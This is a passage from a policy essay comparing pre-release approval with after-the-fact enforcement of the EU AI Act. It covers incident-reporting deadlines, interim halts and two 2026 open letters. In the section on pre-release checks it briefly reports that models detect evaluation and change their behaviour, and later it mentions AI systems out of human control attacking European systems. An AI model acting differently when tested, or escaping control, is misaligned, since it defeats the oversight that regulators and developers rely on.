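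Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability gives weaker incentives when companies might not be sued or might be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. Enforcement lag fits into this model as another source of weakness, because at a discount rate of 10%, a five-year wait reduces deterrence as much as a 38% chance that the company will never have to pay.

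A regulator can investigate and fine a company even where no victim would sue. But a fine, like damages in a lawsuit, can't recover more than the company has, and in Ireland its collection also has to wait for the courts.

### Checks before release

Aviation is the usual model for strict control before a product is used. CeSIA's newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures* describes the EU's 1,389-page standard for large aircraft. Any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour, or less than one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The manufacturer must meet the standard before the aircraft may carry passengers.

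AI developers have nothing comparable. Engineers can work out how often a valve or an engine fails, but there is no accepted method for quantifying the chance that a language model will help with a cyberattack. Test results can also mislead. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A model could therefore pass every test and behave differently after release.

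American regulation of medical devices is a closer precedent. By early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its application, so it does not need new approval for every update. This is a good answer to the objection that approval cannot keep up with software, but the plan can cover only changes the manufacturer can predict. Most of the authorised devices do one narrow task, and Rost found none based on generative AI.

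The EU does not require approval before a general-purpose model is released. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, however, providers of the most capable models must give the AI Office information in stages. They notify the office when they expect a model in training to become powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules. Under the Code of Practice, they also submit a general safety plan and, by the time of release, a report on the specific model, though the report can be up to 15 business days late. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Its authority to do so is uncertain because it is unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing.

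Mandatory approval would cause delays of its own. If a review took three months, a company that released four models every seven weeks would have about seven under review at any time. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people to cover all companies, while METR, an independent organisation, employs 30 people mainly to test for the risks of agents. The office could review each generation of models once and then check only significant changes, much as the FDA does with planned updates.

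A late approval also delays the product for everyone who would have benefited from it. The loss may be small for a hiring tool, but a year's delay to software that detects cancer could lead to deaths.

### Reporting incidents within days

Reporting duties shorten the detection stage, which can otherwise last for months. Article 73 of the AI Act sets reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk systems. For providers of the most capable models, the Act requires only a report without undue delay, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines similar to those in Article 73.

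| Incident | High-risk systems | Most capable models, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to health or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under Article 73, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident must take appropriate measures within seven days. On paper, at most 22 days pass between a company learning of the incident and the authority's first response. This is faster than enforcement under the GDPR has ever been, but these deadlines depend on the high-risk rules, most of which will not apply until December 2027.

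For general-purpose models, the Act leaves the response to the Commission's discretion, although a provider that has signed the Code must suggest what the Commission should do. The Code is voluntary, and Meta has not signed it.

A weakness of the deadlines is that they begin only when the company knows that its system was involved in a serious incident. The Code's five-day limit would have cut almost all of the four months that passed before outsiders exposed the RubyGems incident, but no limit applied unless the incident was serious enough to count. Gardhouse and colleagues expect companies to struggle to establish that their agents caused harm, because several companies may each hold part of the evidence.

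The AI Office's whistleblower channel can make up for some of this, because employees may know about an incident that their employer considers too minor to report.

### Interim measures, time limits and lawsuits

An interim measure reduces the more important delay, because it stops the practice before the authority has finished its investigation. But a regulator that acts within days will probably make more errors. The Irish High Court found errors in the DPC's TikTok decision even after a 43-month inquiry.

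Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely and how large the harm is. A temporary halt is justified if:

*probability of harm > cost of the halt ÷ size of the harm*

If stopping a model for a month costs its developer €30 million and the possible harm is €5 billion, the halt is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.6%. For a false statement by a chatbot, where the harm is perhaps €10,000, even certain harm would not justify a halt, and an order to correct the statement would be enough. The formula is hard to apply because regulators seldom have a reliable estimate of the probability, but it shows why they can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the harm would be irreversible.

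Time limits on investigations help with cumulative harm. In the Facebook case, the new 15-month limit would have brought the draft decision forward by almost two years. But 15 months is still slow compared with AI development, since Google would release about 37 models in that time at its recent pace. The limit also does not cover cases under the AI Act.

Private lawsuits would let people act without waiting for a regulator, but the AI Act does not give individuals a right to sue companies that break it. They have to sue under another law, such as the GDPR or equality law. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules are due to cover software, including AI, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination alone. Lawsuits also vary greatly in speed. A court in Cologne refused within weeks to stop Meta's AI training, while Max Schrems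 needed 11 years to win access to his Facebook data.

### When rules come late

Supporters of enforcement after the fact can reply that rules made in advance are slow too. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its requirements for hiring tools will apply from December 2027, 80 months later, whereas the Facebook complaint took 55 months.

Rules can also become outdated before they apply. When general-purpose models appeared during the AI Act negotiations, legislators had to add new provisions, because EU product law assumes that a product has a specific purpose. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, call this an example of the "technology pacing problem". AI agents spread after the Act had passed. Even the Act's basic categories are hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which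 experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%.

Some of the delay was avoidable. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, CeSIA argues that the Commission did not have to postpone the high-risk rules for lack of technical standards, because Article 41 of the Act allowed it to write provisional "common specifications" instead. The criticism is fair, though the specifications would also have taken time. The Code of Practice, which covers far fewer companies, needed nine months and more than a thousand participants. More than 50 civil society organisations, experts and academics had already opposed the delay in Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

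Once a late rule applies, it covers every company at the same time, whereas the delay in ex post enforcement starts again with each case. The EU will go through the 80 months only once, provided it does not have to rewrite the rules for every new kind of AI.

The Commission's record under the DMA suggests that writing rules in advance can also make later enforcement faster. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the DMA as a break with competition law because it declares certain conduct unfair from the outset. The Commission still enforces the DMA after the fact, and companies do not need prior approval. The new ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs works the same way.

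### Two open letters

In autumn 2026 two open letters asked EU leaders for nearly opposite things. In November the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain, together with CeSIA, wrote to the European Council of heads of state and government. According to Uuk, two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did several researchers. The signatories argue that systemic risk rose sharply during the year because the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, can carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and because AI systems out of human control have attacked European computer systems. They want full enforcement of the AI Act and EU support for an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

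The signatories who demand full enforcement are mostly asking for better enforcement after the fact, which they do not treat as hopeless. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies report, which would make both early warnings and later cases more reliable. But their examples are sudden harms, and removing a model from the market comes too late to help the first victims of those.

Others want control earlier. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie announced, urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, before meaningful intervention becomes impossible. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That month von der Leyen also wanted to slow their development (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for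 pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Companies have so far made promises instead. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French declaration that commits them to shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA considers the declaration toothless (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

In the other letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (15 October 2026), 59 leaders from science, technology and business say that Europe must protect safety and fundamental rights but is "burying our innovators in bureaucracy". They call the postponement and simplification of the AI Act a welcome start and want the EU to simplify its other digital laws too. They do not discuss when enforcement should happen, but their complaint fits the case for acting later. Every company has to pay for advance compliance, including those whose products would never harm anyone, while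 an investigation after the fact burdens only the companies under suspicion. Young companies can least afford advance compliance.

The Commission's position lies between the two. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act strong enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or bans. That threat will deter companies only if they expect the Commission to carry it out.

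The two letters conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different companies. The November signatories worry about the few developers of the most capable models. Those models can cause sudden and irreversible harm, and their developers can afford a review before release. The54 speaks largely for start-ups, most of which cannot build such models. The EU could check the few large developers in advance and mainly investigate start-ups afterwards.

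The dispute remains open for products such as the hiring tool. Small companies make many of them, and their harm builds up month by month. A quick order to fix a biased tool would protect applicants at a lower cost to start-ups than a review before every release. But under the AI Act a national authority must first evaluate the tool, and the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation.
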